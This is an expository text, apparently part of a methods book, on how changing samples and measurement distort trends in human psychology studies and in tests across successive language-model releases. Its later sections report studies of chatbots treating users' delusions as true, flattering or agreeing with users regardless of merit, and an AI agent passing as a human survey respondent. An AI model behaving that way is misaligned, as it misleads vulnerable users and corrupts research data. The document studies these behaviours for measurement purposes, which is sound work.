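Even if the items keep their meaning, the average score can change because different people take the test. The German students in the last example represented all the country's 15-year-olds each time, but few samples in a cross-temporal meta-analysis are this representative. Most researchers use a convenient participant pool, such as psychology students at their own university or, more recently, people who answer online surveys for money. These pools have changed a great deal since the 1950s.

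### The arithmetic of a changing mix

Suppose a participant pool contains two groups, which average 16 and 13 points on a narcissism questionnaire, and these averages stay the same over time. If the first group makes up 70% of the participants, the overall mean is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 13 = 15.1. If its share later drops to 50%, the overall mean falls to 14.5, a decline of 0.6 points caused entirely by the change in who takes part.

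The false trend equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in share, here 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. This shows whether a suspected change in the mix is large enough to matter. NPI scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so 0.6 points is a d of less than 0.1. For the same change in shares to produce a fall of a third of a standard deviation, the groups would have to differ by about 12 points, which is implausibly large for a personality trait. Several smaller changes in the mix could still add up to a larger false trend.

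A change in who takes part can also hide a real trend. If both groups' means had risen by 0.6 points while their shares of the sample went from 70/30 to 50/50, the overall mean would have stayed at 15.1.

Researchers can remove the effect of a changing mix by reweighting, that is, by calculating the later mean with the earlier shares. In the first example this gives 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 13 = 15.1, so the fall disappears. In the second it gives 15.7, which reveals the hidden rise. The choice of shares matters if the groups change by different amounts. If the first group rises by a point and the second falls by a point, the mean rises by 0.4 with 70/30 weights and stays the same with 50/50 weights. Both results are correct, so it is better to also report each group separately.

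Reweighting requires an average for each group, which many papers don't give. In the original narcissism meta-analysis, for instance, only about half of the samples had separate averages for men and women. If a paper gives only the percentage of women, the analyst has to estimate the difference between men and women by comparing samples with many women to samples with few, and those samples may differ in other ways.

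Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Suppose half of the first group attends selective colleges and averages 17, while the other half attends less selective ones and averages 15. If the selective share shrinks to a quarter, the group's average falls from 16 to 15.5. Reweighting the two main groups doesn't remove this fall, so the fall looks like a change in people.

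### How the student population changed

Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, cite census figures showing that the share of American adults aged 25 or over who had completed four years of college rose from 4.6% in 1940 to 37.9% in 2021. The share with at least some college education rose from 10% to 63% over the same period.

The students became more varied as their numbers grew. Women have outnumbered men since about 1980. Black, Hispanic and Asian American students make up a much larger share than they did in the 1960s, and many more students come from families that could not have afforded college before the Second World War. Any of these changes can shift the average of a trait on which the groups differ. The growing share of women probably had this effect in later conformity experiments.

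One remedy is to look for the trend within each group. Twenge and Foster did this with the University of California data. According to The Jury Expert, they reported that narcissism rose within ethnic groups between 2002 and 2007, so a change in the ethnic mix can't explain that rise.

Academic selection is harder to account for than sex because students rarely report it. If colleges admitted people strictly by IQ, the average student would have an IQ of about 126 if the top 10% of the population attended, and about 112 if the top half did. Real colleges select much more loosely, so their averages are lower and would fall less as enrolment grew, but enrolment probably could not have grown this much without some fall. Uttl and colleagues point out that if 80% of people went to college and averaged 115, the other 20% would have to average 40 to keep the population average at 100.

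### Undergraduates' IQ since the 1940s

To measure the fall, Uttl and colleagues pooled 106 samples of American and Canadian students (9,902 people) who had taken a Wechsler adult intelligence test since 1939. An IQ score compares a person with the sample that the publisher tested to set the norms. Because scores in the general population were rising, people tested long after the norms were set scored too high. Uttl and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.3 points for each year between the setting of the norms and the test. For example, a University of Maryland sample tested in 1990 averaged 111.8 on norms from 1954, which the correction reduced to 101.0.

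In the American samples, students' corrected average fell by about 0.19 points a year, from about 118 in the late 1930s to 102 in 2022. Their lead over the rest of the population shrank, but their ability did not decline. The population was gaining about 0.3 points a year, so students still gained about 0.1 points a year in absolute terms.

The publisher's own norming samples show the same process at every level of education:

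| Years of education | Share of sample, about 1978 | Average IQ, about 1978 | Share of sample, 2007 | Average IQ, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 15% | 87 | 10% | 82 |
| 9–11 | 25% | 96 | 11% | 86 |
| 12 | 35% | 100 | 29% | 96 |
| 13–15 | 13% | 107 | 24% | 101 |
| 16 or more | 11% | 115 | 27% | 107 |

Every group's average fell, but the whole sample's average stayed close to 100, where the test publisher sets it. Someone with an IQ of 103 who would once have stopped after high school might now go to college. That person leaves a group whose average is below 103 and joins one whose average is above it, so both averages fall.

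A cross-temporal meta-analysis restricted to students compares a small, selected part of one generation with a much larger part of another, even though the restriction seems to hold education constant. If students' average IQ relative to the general population fell by 16 points, a trait that correlates with IQ at 0.2 would shift by about 0.2 standard deviations among students, even if people with a given IQ had not changed. That is more than half the size of the disputed rise in narcissism, which was about a third of a standard deviation.

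#### How secure is the decline?

The direction of the trend is easy to believe, but its size is less certain because universities differ. In 2003, students at Harvard had a corrected average of 122.5 and students at San Diego State 95.6, a gap larger than the whole decline over eight decades. Uttl and colleagues added each university's 2021 SAT scores to the model where they could, and the slope was still −0.17 a year.

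Comparisons within single universities are less consistent. The corrected average fell by 14 points at Michigan State between 1953 and 1982, and by 3 points at Harvard between 1944 and 2003. It was the same at Florida State in 1953 and 2006, and it rose by more than 8 points at Ball State between 1978 and 2014. These comparisons are rough because several of the samples had fewer than 100 students, but they suggest that much of the national decline may come from the growth of less selective colleges rather than a steady fall at individual colleges.

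The correction for old norms is also rough. In 1983, 72 students at Marquette University took three versions of the test. If the correction worked perfectly, their three corrected averages would have been about equal, but they were 105.0, 110.7 and 114.8. At other universities where students took two versions, the difference was usually only two or three points. The correction has little effect on the slope, since uncorrected scores also fell, by 0.17 points a year, but it lowers the end of the line in 2022 from 106.7 to 102.

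The figure of 102 for today's students comes from the end of a trend line, where there is little data. Only five samples, with 425 students in total, date from the 2010s, and one sample includes 276 of them. The five corrected averages range from 99 to 113. Their mean is 102 when weighted by sample size and 105 when weighted equally.

Mezha.Media reported that the paper had been accepted for publication in early January 2024, and it appeared in ScienceOpen Research on 1 May. The team's later conference poster, *University Students’ Average IQ Has Declined to the Population Average* (Uttl, Sikma and Surjko, 2026), reports average IQs of 101 and 103 in two large samples that took tests other than the Wechsler. An error in correcting the Wechsler scores can't explain those results, but two samples can't represent all students.

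Uttl and colleagues go too far when they tell employers that graduates are no longer more capable than people without degrees. In the 2007 norming sample, people with at least 16 years of education still scored 11 points higher on average than people who had stopped after 12.

### A representative survey of high school students

The makeup of high school seniors has changed less than that of college students, because most American teenagers were already reaching the last year of school well before the 1970s. The Monitoring the Future study surveys a nationally representative sample of seniors every year. *Rethinking "Generation Me"* (Trzesniewski and Donnellan, 2010) used data from that study, covering 477,380 seniors between 1976 and 2006.

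Language Log's *Is self-involvement really increasing in American youth?* quotes a conclusion that there was "little evidence of meaningful change" in a long list of characteristics, including individualism, hopelessness, happiness, loneliness, antisocial behavior, and time spent working or watching television.

If all 477,380 seniors had answered a question, a correlation of only 0.003 between their answers and the year would have been statistically significant. Trzesniewski and Donnellan therefore judged whether a change was meaningful by its size, using the threshold of 0.10 mentioned earlier. They defended this choice in *Groundhog Day versus Alice in Wonderland, Red Herrings versus Swedish Fishes*, a reply to their critics, and added that a young person's stage of development probably matters more than their generation.

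Twenge and Campbell argue in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* that Trzesniewski and Donnellan's analysis covers only 15% of the Monitoring the Future survey's variables and ignores many others that show rising individualism. They report falling trust and civic interest, and rising expectations, materialism and self-satisfaction. They attribute the few results that don't fit this trend to problems with how the survey measured some traits and how Trzesniewski and Donnellan labeled them.

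The objection about measurement is worth taking seriously because large surveys have room for only a few questions on each trait, and brief scales contain a lot of measurement error. If half the variance in a brief scale is error, a trait could rise by half a standard deviation over the period and the correlation between scores and year would be only about 0.10. That rise would barely count as meaningful by Trzesniewski and Donnellan's threshold, although it is larger than the disputed rise in narcissism.

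The objection about item choice is weaker. A survey with hundreds of questions will contain many that moved in the direction a researcher expects, so choosing 15% of them can mislead, but so can pointing to the ones that rose. In The Jury Expert, for example, Twenge presents rising self-regard alongside the finding that high school students became about twice as likely to report an A average, even though fewer of them did many hours of homework. But if teachers were giving higher grades, the students may have reported their grades accurately.

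Twenge also argues there that small changes can matter, because the effect of secondhand smoke on lung cancer is less than a quarter the size of the change in narcissism and has still led to restrictive laws. But those laws exist because lung cancer kills people, and a small effect on deaths can matter more than a much larger effect on how many students agree that people should "do their own thing".

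On balance, the survey is good evidence against a large change in the character of American teenagers, though Twenge and Campbell are right that some attitudes changed. The survey cannot rule out moderate changes in traits it measured with only a few questions, because representative sampling keeps the samples comparable but does not improve the measures.

A representative sample correctly reflects changes in the mix of people. American high school seniors, for example, became more ethnically diverse between 1976 and 2006. A trend across representative samples of seniors therefore shows how the average senior changed, and researchers still have to compare or reweight groups to find out whether similar seniors changed.

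### Experienced participants

Since about 2010, many psychologists have recruited participants through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people complete short tasks for pay. These participants are older and more varied than students, and they have often taken part in studies before. *Online panels in social science research* notes that some Mechanical Turk workers have completed dozens or even hundreds of studies. Researchers also favor experienced workers, since standard practice is to accept only those who have completed at least 100 tasks with a 95% approval rating.

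Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, tested whether effects shrink when participants have done the same tasks before. They asked people who had completed 12 experimental tasks online to repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.82 the first time to 0.63 the second, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*.

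The effect shrank most when people switched to a different condition. In many experiments, a lingering influence from the first condition could explain this. Suppose one group estimates the height of a mountain after seeing a high number and another after seeing a low one. Someone who saw the high number last week may still be influenced by it when they see the low one, which would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of this mechanism, however, and practice or extra thought could also have contributed.

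A change in the mix of participants can shift effect sizes as well as average scores. The expected d is 0.82 if everyone in a pool is new to a task, but about 0.73 if half of them have done it before. In a meta-analysis, this drop could look like a change in human psychology, although 0.09 is a modest decline and few real pools would contain so many people who had done the same task.

Experience can also raise a score. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* reports that experienced Mechanical Turk workers do better than less experienced people on other platforms on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Someone who has seen the problems before may remember the trick, so average scores can rise without anyone becoming more reflective. According to the same article, however, few studies on Mechanical Turk have shown an actual effect of prior exposure.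 Memory and reaction-time tasks, whose purpose is hard to guess, seem much less affected.

It is risky to assume that an effect disappeared because participants had become more experienced. Several experiments on Mechanical Turk failed to find that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* tested whether experience explained this by repeating the experiment with only inexperienced participants. The effect did not appear among them either, so experience was probably not the reason.

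### Answers written by AI

Online participants can now ask a chatbot to write their answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares answers generated by language models with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The generated answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups.

Chatbot-generated survey answers could easily look like a social trend. Suppose human answers average 3.5 on a five-point scale of warmth toward some group, and chatbot answers average 4. If 20% of the later answers come from a chatbot, the average rises to 3.6, and a researcher might conclude that prejudice has declined. If the chatbot answers are also more alike than the human ones, the standard deviation is likely to shrink, which makes d larger.

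Estimates of how often participants use AI to answer surveys vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants in total and found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced its use but did not necessarily improve the data. Moving a long-running study from one platform to the other could therefore create a sudden change in the answers.

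*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses more direct evidence. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, then compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records of completed studies. AI assistance was rare, and a small number of workers accounted for much of it. Chat histories are better evidence than the results of detection software, which makes many errors. But these histories came from people willing to share them, who may be more honest than most, and they don't show the use of other chatbots.

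Programs that complete a whole survey without a person are a separate problem. They make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also found little sign of them so far, though two of its authors work for Prolific. This may change, because in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent whose survey answers were indistinguishable from a person's.

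In older online data, human fraud is probably a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Leib Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the payment. Careless answers from such people add error to both conditions of an experiment, which can make the measured effect smaller.

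### Participants who know the experiment

A famous experiment can show a smaller effect over time because more participants have heard of it. Suppose people who don't recognize Asch's experiment go along with the majority on 37% of critical trials, and people who do recognize it go along on 5%. If 30% of participants come to recognize it, the overall rate falls to about 27%. This matches the ten-point decline Bond and Smith estimated for American students, though nobody in this example has become more independent. The participants who recognize the experiment might still give in to a group of colleagues at work, where they don't suspect an experiment.

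Participants' knowledge of an experiment can also strengthen its measured effect. Someone who recognizes Milgram's experiment knows that the shocks are fake and may continue to 450 volts because doing so harms no one. As the experiment became better known, measured obedience could have risen for this reason while real willingness to hurt a stranger stayed the same or fell.

Experimenters usually deal with participants who already know about the experiment by asking afterward whether they recognized it, and excluding those who did. But a participant who gave in to the majority might falsely claim to have seen through the experiment to avoid embarrassment, and excluding such people would make the sample look more independent than it was. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about psychology courses and famous experiments some weeks beforehand, among many unrelated questions. They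 could then compare people who knew about the experiment with people who didn't, and reweight the results so that each group makes up a fixed share of the sample.

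## What has been measured across successive language models

Researchers now repeat tests on language models much as psychologists repeat questionnaires on students, and some of the changes they find are far larger than most human trends. The estimated cooperation rate of American students rose by 8 percentage points in 61 years, while one developer's models went up by 48 points over a few releases. The studies make three different comparisons:

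- Some test one named service at two dates. Developers can replace the model behind a name without changing the name, so this comparison can show that users get different answers than before, but not what the developer changed.
- Others test successive releases in one series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI. They can show that behavior differs between releases, although the releases often differ in size as well.
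- Surveys arrange many developers' models by release date. They come closest to a cross-temporal meta-analysis and can show whether models in general have moved, unless the mix of developers and model sizes changed too.

### One service at two dates

The best-known early example is a comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked it whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

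A change in a model's default answer can produce these figures. On a list that contains only primes, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor made this criticism in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. They also noticed that the March version listed a number's possible divisors without trying them. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

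The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), published in a journal in 2024, added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite and correctly identified only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% reported originally.

The March version seems to have done more than guess, however. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall accuracy of 84% means that it also recognized about 70% of the composites. The critics probably found a much lower rate because they tested only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most of those were easy to recognize because more than four-fifths of the composites in this range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

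Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to work step by step. With that instruction, its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without it, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so about 24 of the 33 points come from the June version no longer benefiting from the instruction. The full drop matters to someone whose software relies on that prompt, but it is a poor measure of mathematical ability. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%, so the results don't support a general decline in OpenAI's models.

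*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots respond to people with delusions. Another language model played the user in 14 scenarios, such as mania or a vaccine conspiracy, for 20 turns each. Graders counted negative behaviors, such as treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October 2025, GPT-5, tested through OpenAI's programming interface, showed far more positive behaviors than negative ones. In August, the model under the same name had shown about ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones.

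The August results came from an earlier project that had run the same scenarios. A general difference in procedure between the two rounds is unlikely to explain the change in results, because GPT-4o was tested in both and hardly changed. GPT-4o did show nearly twice as much negative behavior through the programming interface as in the ordinary chat window, even though OpenAI describes the two as versions of the same model. Results from one interface may therefore be a poor guide to what most users see.

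A model's behavior may change even when its name supposedly refers to one fixed model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in answering yes-or-no questions halved in seven weeks under an unchanged identifier, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The data can't show which part of the provider's system changed.

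Two dates are usually too few to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines companies that resell access to language models and flags those whose accuracy differs from that of the official service. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, 7 had gained or lost a flag. Nobody knows how many flags would have changed if the services had stayed the same. More dates help. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models across more than 100 days. With a series that long, researchers can see whether answers changed abruptly on one day or only fluctuated.

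### Successive releases in one series

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited four series of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), which anyone can download and keep. Three generations of each series were tested on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. With 200 items per benchmark and three versions of the prompt, this came to 180 evaluations and about 36,000 item decisions.

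From one generation to the next, a score changed by 8.0 points on average, in one direction or the other. If the models had not changed at all, chance alone would have produced an average of about 2.2 points. Nineteen of the 40 changes (47.5%) were downward. These are the averages for each series, calculated from the published scores:

| Series | Average size of a change | Changes that were downward | Average change, counting direction |
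|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 points | 7 of 10 | −3.2 |
| Yi | 8.6 points | 3 of 10 | +7.3 |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | 5 of 10 | +4.0 |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 4 of 10 | +1.2 |

The 40 changes averaged 8 points but varied widely. Four of them account for a third of the total movement, and Mistral's scores moved little more than chance would explain. Qwen's score on a test of social bias went from 41% to 65% and back to 43%, so a researcher who had skipped the middle generation would have reported almost no change. Human averages rarely reverse direction like this, and a straight line through three releases would summarize the scores poorly.

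The audit is good evidence for Fan and colleagues' only claim, that a developer shouldn't assume an old score applies to a new release, but it is weaker evidence about what changed. The models were small, four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and three of the eight new releases were larger than their predecessors. When Fan and colleagues left those three out, the average change was still 7.7 points, so size alone can't explain the result. They also cut off every reply after 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), which may have lowered the scores of releases that reason at greater length.

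Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, studied risk-taking and emotional style in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure result and a gamble, and rated its happiness from 0 to 100 after every two or three choices. They compared the results with those of 747 people from an earlier study.

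GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. This fits the team's hypothesis that newer models become more human-like, but the results for loss aversion and happiness don't. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed about as much loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as people did, but GPT-4.1 showed much less. All four models gave higher happiness ratings than people did, with no clear change from one release to the next. The people saw the gambles as pie charts while the models read descriptions, so the comparison among models is more reliable than the one with people.

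The largest changes are in cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's Gemini Flash models cooperated 8.3% of the time in generation 2.0, 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Affonso also reports a fall for OpenAI, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but Nano is a smaller kind of model than Mini.

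Cooperation in these games depends heavily on model size. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. Among OpenAI's Mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%, and among its Nano models it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. But GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48.4% of the time. The evidence therefore supports a decline among OpenAI's small models, but not across all its models.

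An average cooperation rate can also hide changes between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round but never in the tenth and last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

Political answers have shifted too. Aksoy, Weber and Rutinowski, in *Applied Stochastic Models in Business and Industry*, compared 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated versions so that others can repeat the test. The newer models appeared less left-leaning. *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an earlier study by Yifei Liu and colleagues, which found a similar shift based on 3,000 answers per model, though all the versions remained on the libertarian left.

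In *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, Naser (2026) followed moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that neither Naser nor the teams led by Chen and Kirgis state how small a change their methods could detect. This omission matters more for a shift of a few points in moral values than for a complete reversal like the one in GPT-5.

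### Surveys of many developers' models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a trend among 106 models, but only for some wordings. Parikh compared a neutral question about a cat's name, "Is Luna the better choice?", with "Luna is the better choice, right?" The older GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often with the second wording, while the recent GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Within six developers' series, release order correlated at −0.50 with this difference.

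When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation resisted the "right?" version, and the correlation with release order was only −0.11. When the user said they had settled on Luna, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models have apparently come to resist one way of seeking agreement, which is much narrower than a general decline in sycophancy. The two surveys could easily both be right, because Conlon and Schwardmann scored whole replies to people facing a decision, while Parikh allowed only yes or no.

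A changing mix of models can create a false trend, as a changing mix of students can. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measures how unusual the one-word answers of 105 models are. To keep the mix of developers from affecting the result, the researchers looked within each of six developers' series and found that newer models gave more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27). But the series include both small and large models. When the researchers compared small models only with small ones and large only with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant.

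Even when the mix is stable, release date is correlated with many other differences between models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models' moral judgments differ more from those of Americans as the models become more capable. Newer models are usually more capable, so a trend by release date could be due to capability.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that release date correlates at −0.68 with how "responsible" a model is when it carries out tasks and at −0.53 with how "energetic" it is. These are ecological correlations, since each model's score is an average over many tasks. The trait names can also mislead. "Energetic" refers to whether a model comments on its own actions with cheerful interjections, and developers may simply have trained newer models to be terse.

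### Asch's experiment with language models

Several teams have adapted Asch's conformity experiment for language models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It replaced Asch's line comparisons with ten sentences that each had a missing word, because filling in words is easy for a language model, just as judging lines is easy for people.

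Each model first completed every sentence 100 times in its own words. It then answered multiple-choice questions about the same sentences, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 other "participants". The participants all chose whichever of two words the model had picked less often when alone. The researchers measured how many percentage points more often the model picked that word after reading their answers.

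With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points when the model often wrote both words itself. When the model had never written the participants' word, the shift was 30 points if that word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, 24 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it was unrelated. The group's influence increased with size up to five participants and then leveled off. Bond and Smith assumed roughly the same pattern for people, but their curve levels off at three.

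The most interesting result is that the models almost never chose the unrelated word. It is probably the closest equivalent to Asch's clearly wrong lines, which people still chose 37% of the time. The models switched only between answers that were already plausible, which resembles taking advice more than giving in to a group.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) follows Asch's design more closely by having seven participants all give the same wrong answer to a question that has a correct answer. It compares the models' conformity with a human rate of about 32% from Asch's first report, and examines how conformity varies with model size, task type, task difficulty and developer.

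Neither study compares generations, and no published experiment seems to have applied the same Asch-style procedure to successive releases. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested two Google models from different generations, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, but the models are also of different kinds. Gemini 4 Argon gave the same answers so consistently that only two of its questions were of the type with the largest shift, compared with eight for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Parikh's survey comes closest to a test across generations, but it covers pressure from a single user, not a group.

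### Retesting old models

Researchers can give a current test to a stored language model from several years ago, but they can't give one to the students of 1982 as they were then. Fan and colleagues ran all 12 models on the same items with the same software. This removes many of the problems with measuring trends in people, such as outdated items and changes in procedure between decades. It also separates a model's year of release from the year of testing, whereas studies that test each new class of students once can't separate cohort from year of testing.

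With open models, researchers can also test copies saved during training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 such copies from 30 models and recorded how far each one changed its verdicts on moral questions when a user disagreed. In most models, this yielding appeared before the later training stage that turns a model into a chatbot. Its average strength then rose in some models and fell in others. Models with similar averages yielded on different questions, so a stable average between two releases wouldn't show that users could sway both on the same questions.

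Researchers can retest only models that are still available. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, and they eventually stop offering old versions. Three of the models in Parikh's survey became unavailable before the researcher could test one of the wordings on them. After a model is withdrawn, researchers have only its published scores, as they do for past students. The oldest models are usually withdrawn first, and they matter most for estimating the slope of a trend.

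A stored model also lacks the hidden instructions and safety filters of the chat service that people used, which may explain why GPT-4o behaved so differently in the chat window. A researcher who retests an old model through a programming interface may therefore precisely measure behavior that few users encountered.

### One release is one system

Unlike answers from a thousand students, a thousand answers from GPT-4.1 all come from one system. They vary because the model's output is partly random and because the prompts differ. Collecting more answers makes the average for that model more precise but doesn't increase the number of models sampled. Affonso's study, for example, contains 826,990 decisions but covers only 25 models.

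Wang and colleagues report d values above 1.0 for the increases in gambling from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Such values would be enormous for a difference between generations of students, but d has a different meaning here because they divided by the standard deviation across sessions of the same model, which depends on session length.

If a model gambles on each trial with probability 0.5, its gambling rate will have a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points across sessions of 90 trials. If the next release gambles 5.3 points more often, d is 1.0. With 360 trials per session, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points, and the same difference would give a d of 2.0.

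Among people, a longer test has little effect on d because their true gambling rates differ. If those rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the same 5.3-point difference would give a d of about 0.33 with 90 trials and 0.35 with 360. Wang and colleagues also found that newer models choose more consistently, which would tend to shrink the spread between sessions and increase d further.

It is therefore even more important to state the divisor when reporting d for models than when reporting it for people. To compare models with people, it would make more sense to divide by the standard deviation among people who did the same task. Wang and colleagues had 747 such people. The difference in percentage points is often clearer still. Affonso reports Cohen's h, which depends only on the two rates, so there is no divisor to choose.

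Researchers who want to generalize about releases have to count each model as one observation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) does this for 15 models, recording among other things the day each first treated a user's delusions as a clinical matter. One comparison is between three models from Anthropic's 4.5 generation and five older ones. There are only 56 ways to pick three models out of eight, so the smallest p-value the test could produce was 1/56, or 0.018, even if the two groups didn't overlap. Running more conversations with the same eight models would not have lowered this minimum.

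## Whether a test measures the same thing in successive models

Even when researchers give two releases of a language model the same questionnaire on the same day, a difference in scores may have little to do with the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure. The newer release may use the answer scale differently or be better at recognizing a test. If another language model grades the replies, that grader may also have changed.

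### Separating a trait from a response bias

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labeled option whatever the item says. To detect it, questionnaire designers mix forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

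In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The inventory measures five traits, each with a nearly even mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. They also used 24 measures of risk preference that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study, including questionnaires and lottery choices.

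They describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait level and b is the response bias. The key k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If F and R are a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse-keyed items, then

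trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias. A respondent who averages 4 on both kinds of item has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

The two averages, F and R, correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively when they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Under this equation, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation. Bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

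These percentages depend on which models are in the sample, and this sample ranged from very small open models to leading commercial ones. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item in the inventory. Without them, the published correlations imply a share of 78% to 87%, so those five can't explain the result.

Response bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. If some models choose high numbers for everything and others choose low numbers, their answers to different items will correlate strongly as long as all the items are scored in the same direction. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for models, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced questionnaires, it fell to around zero. Across 29 questionnaires, the correlation between consistency and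 the share of reverse-keyed items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

Behavioral tasks had the same problem. A model that tends to choose option B will appear risk-seeking if B is always the gamble. An increase in how often the gamble is chosen from one release to the next is therefore hard to interpret unless the gamble appears equally often under each label.

### How a falling bias could look like a trend

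Suppose an older and a newer model have the same level of neuroticism, 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the newer one has less response bias. The equation gives these averages:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Trait level | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Response bias | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average answer to forward items | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Average answer to reverse-keyed items | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Score on a scale of forward items only | 3.3 | 2.7 |
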